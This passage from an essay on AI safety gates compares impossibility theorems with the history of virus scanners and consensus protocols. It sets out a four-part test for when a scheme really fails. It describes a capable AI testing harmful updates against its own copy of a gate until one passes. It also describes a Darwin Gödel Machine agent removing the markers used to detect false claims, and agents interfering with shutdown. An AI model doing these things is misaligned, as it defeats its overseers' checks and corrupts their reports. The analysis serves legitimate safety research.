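The other reply is that a capable AI may search for the cases a scheme misses. Yampolskiy includes a list of reasons for pessimism from Rob Bensinger of MIRI, one of which is that optimisation often steers systems towards flaws in their safety measures.

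Suppose a gate wrongly accepts one in a million harmful updates. If engineers accidentally submit 100 harmful updates, the chance that the gate accepts any of them is 0.01 percent. But suppose an AI can test harmful updates on its own copy of the gate before submitting one. After a million independent tries, the chance that it has found one that passes is 63 percent. After three million it is 95 percent, so the gate's low error rate offers almost no protection against such an AI.

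This is a serious problem for any argument that a scheme is safe because its failures are rare. But it doesn't depend on undecidability, because an AI could exploit an ordinary bug in the same way. The theorem adds that if a gate has to judge every program, fixing one error always leaves others. If the gate is sound, though, all of its errors are false rejections, which don't help an AI get a harmful update accepted. Searching for errors is dangerous only if the gate sometimes accepts updates it should reject, as nearly every practical gate for trained models does.

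### The virus that no scanner can judge

Computer security has had an impossibility theorem since 1984, when Fred Cohen proved that no detection program can correctly sort all programs into viruses and non-viruses. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. His proof uses a program that runs the detector on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies, like the candidate update that defeats an automatic reviewer.

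Cohen also tested his virus in five attacks on a Unix computer, and each time it gave him full control of the system within an hour. System administrators could learn much more about their immediate danger from these experiments than from the theorem.

Engineers built scanners anyway. The early ones looked for strings of bytes from known viruses, so they missed new viruses. Virus writers then encrypted each copy differently, which left no fixed string to find. Engineers responded with scanners that ran suspicious files in a simulated computer until the virus decrypted itself. Virus writers then added delays to outlast the simulation, which ran for a limited time, and a bounded score has the same weakness.

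Other defences don't depend on recognising viruses. Many systems accept only software with an approved digital signature, and phones prevent each app from accessing other apps' data. These defences block a lot of harmless software and behaviour, but they also stop many viruses that nobody has identified.

All of these defences sometimes fail. In 2000 the ILOVEYOU worm spread because people opened an email attachment. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, used stolen certificates to make some of its files look legitimate. WannaCry spread in 2017 through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, but many people hadn't installed the update. There were false rejections too. In 2010 McAfee's scanner mistook an essential Windows file for a virus and disabled many of its users' computers.

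Cohen's theorem correctly implied that nobody would ever build a perfect scanner. But these failures came from human error, theft and late updates, and the theorem didn't predict any of them. None involved a program that checked a scanner's verdict and did the opposite.

Criminals have done the search from the second reply by hand. A service called Scan4You let them check their malware against many commercial scanners before releasing it, so they could keep editing a file until the scanners missed it. This worked because the scanners had gaps and the criminals could test against them as often as they liked.

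In 2000, David Chess and Steve White of IBM strengthened Cohen's result. Each virus in Cohen's proof defeats a particular detector, but some other detector identifies it correctly. Chess and White described a virus that changes form as it spreads, so that every detector is wrong about some version of it. They still expected the result to have little immediate effect on real virus detection.

### Agreement among unreliable computers

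The second precedent concerns computers that have to agree on something, such as which of two customers bought the last ticket. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that this can't be guaranteed if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one computer may crash. No fixed procedure can ensure both that the working computers never disagree and that they always reach a decision. (A decision that everyone fixed in advance doesn't count.)

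A computer that isn't responding may have crashed or may just be slow. If the other computers wait for it, they may wait forever, but if they go on without it, it may turn out to have acted on a different decision.

The proof builds a witness, here a sequence of message delays rather than a program. It shows that the computers can start in a state where both outcomes are still possible, and that an adversary can always bring them to another such state by delaying the right message. Repeating this keeps them undecided forever, even though every message eventually arrives.

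Engineers responded by designing systems that guarantee agreement but don't guarantee that a decision will be reached. In systems such as Paxos and Raft, a decision among five computers might require three votes. Any two groups of three share at least one computer, so they can't approve conflicting decisions in the same round if no computer votes twice. The system keeps working if two computers crash, but if three do, it waits.

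Raft also makes each computer wait a random time before it tries to become the leader, so two of them rarely compete. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of a tie, the chance of ten ties in a row would be one in ten billion. An endless series of ties remains possible in principle, but its probability is zero.

These systems can still stall. In November 2020, a partly broken network switch at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, left a group of computers running Raft unable to keep a stable leader. Customers had trouble with the company's control panel for more than six hours, though most of that time went to repairing databases afterwards. The theorem didn't predict this failure either. The repeated elections resembled the endless run in its proof, but the proof assumes that every message eventually arrives, and the switch was losing messages.

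The agreement theorem was more useful to engineers than Cohen's because it showed that a system that never disagrees must sometimes be allowed to stall. Engineers could decide in advance what should happen during a stall. Designers of a gate make the same choice when they have it treat a missed deadline as a rejection.

### From a limit to a failure

In both precedents, the theorem was true and engineers still built useful systems. To show that a particular scheme fails, a critic needs four more things:

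1. **A witness.** There must be a specific case that the scheme gets wrong.
2. **A route.** The real system must be able to produce that case or run into it.
3. **A fit.** The case must lie within the scheme's own limits on time, size and permitted actions.
4. **Harm.** The mistake must do damage.

Cohen's program is a specific case that the scanner gets wrong, and a virus writer could build it after buying the scanner. But the program would have to contain the whole scanner and run it to the end, so a limit on size or running time could exclude it. The endless run in the agreement theorem requires an adversary that delays the right message every time, and it stalls the system rather than causing a wrong decision.

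An AI that knows the gate's code could produce the candidate update that Moser and colleagues constructed. But the theorem doesn't apply if the gate has a time limit, and if the gate is sound, the most harm the candidate can do is cause one update to be lost.

Some failures satisfy all four conditions without a theorem. One of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents removed the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims. The case was specific, the agent really produced it, it happened within the experiment's limits, and it gave a false score.

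The conditions also help in judging caps that no theorem covers. Suppose an engineer asks a new model for help on day 3 of Anthropic's wait, describes the job as safety research, and then uses the result to speed up the next model's training. The case is specific and easy to bring about, and the job as described fits the exemption for safety work. The harm is a head start of up to 11 days. This is a better criticism of the wait than any appeal to Rice's theorem, and Anthropic could respond by checking how people use the results.

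A scheme may still be unsafe even if a critic lacks one of the four. Landry and Ellen may be right that some lethal side effect of self-sufficient machines would stay hidden, but they don't give even a toy model, so there is no witness to examine. A company might also fail to find a witness because it hasn't looked hard enough.

The table below compares the theorems from earlier sections.

| Theorem | What it ranges over | Guarantee it rules out | Does it build a witness? | Caps it reaches |
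|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | All programs | A checker that always finishes and is always right about a semantic property | Yes, from the checker's code | Gates that judge what an update will do, and rules that sort research by its effects |
| Containment proof (Alfonseca and colleagues) | All programs and inputs | An exact verdict on harm before a program runs | Yes, by way of the halting problem | Gates that must allow every harmless model and block every harmful one |
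| Löb's theorem, applied to successors | Agents that act only on proofs in the same formal system | A general proof that an equally strong successor's proofs are right | No | Gates where each model must prove that the next model's checks are right |
| Gate theorem (Moser and colleagues) | All programs, judged by an automatic gate | Soundness and completeness together | Yes, from the gate's code | Tests for improvement and, by extension, exact ceilings on ability |
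| Rewrite theorem (Gumbau Mezquita) | All programs, under certain rules for rewriting them | An exact test of whether safety status will survive the next rewrite | Not directly | Gates that certify future versions in advance |
| Error-budget theorem (Scrivens) | Gates whose safe and unsafe updates overlap, with risks that shrink fast enough | Endless useful updates at a finite total risk | No, it limits a total | Gates with an error budget, which become stricter over time |
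| Shutdown theorems (Thornley) | Agents whose preferences meet the listed conditions | An agent that never has reason to influence its shutdown button | It describes choices where an agent would interfere, but not a particular agent | Caps that need the AI's cooperation |
| Law of requisite variety (Ashby) | Regulators whose responses can't merge different disturbances | Fewer outcomes than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses | No, it gives a minimum | Enforcement that needs a separate response to each way round the cap |
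| Good regulator theorem (Conant and Ashby) | The simplest optimal regulators | None, since it describes how they respond | No | None directly |
| "Disobey!" paradox (Yampolskiy) | Anything meant to obey every order | Obedience to every possible order | Yes, the order itself | Only a cap that depends on total obedience |

The second column is the easiest to overlook. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Richard Lipton, who advises that when a proof shows no method of one kind can solve a problem, people should look for methods of another kind. Lipton complains that people who give such proofs are often careless in defining which methods the proofs cover. The agreement theorem's scope was carefully defined. It covered only procedures that leave nothing to chance, so it doesn't apply to Raft, which uses random waits. For a gate, the corresponding step is to restrict which programs an AI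 may submit, so that the gate no longer has to check every possible program.
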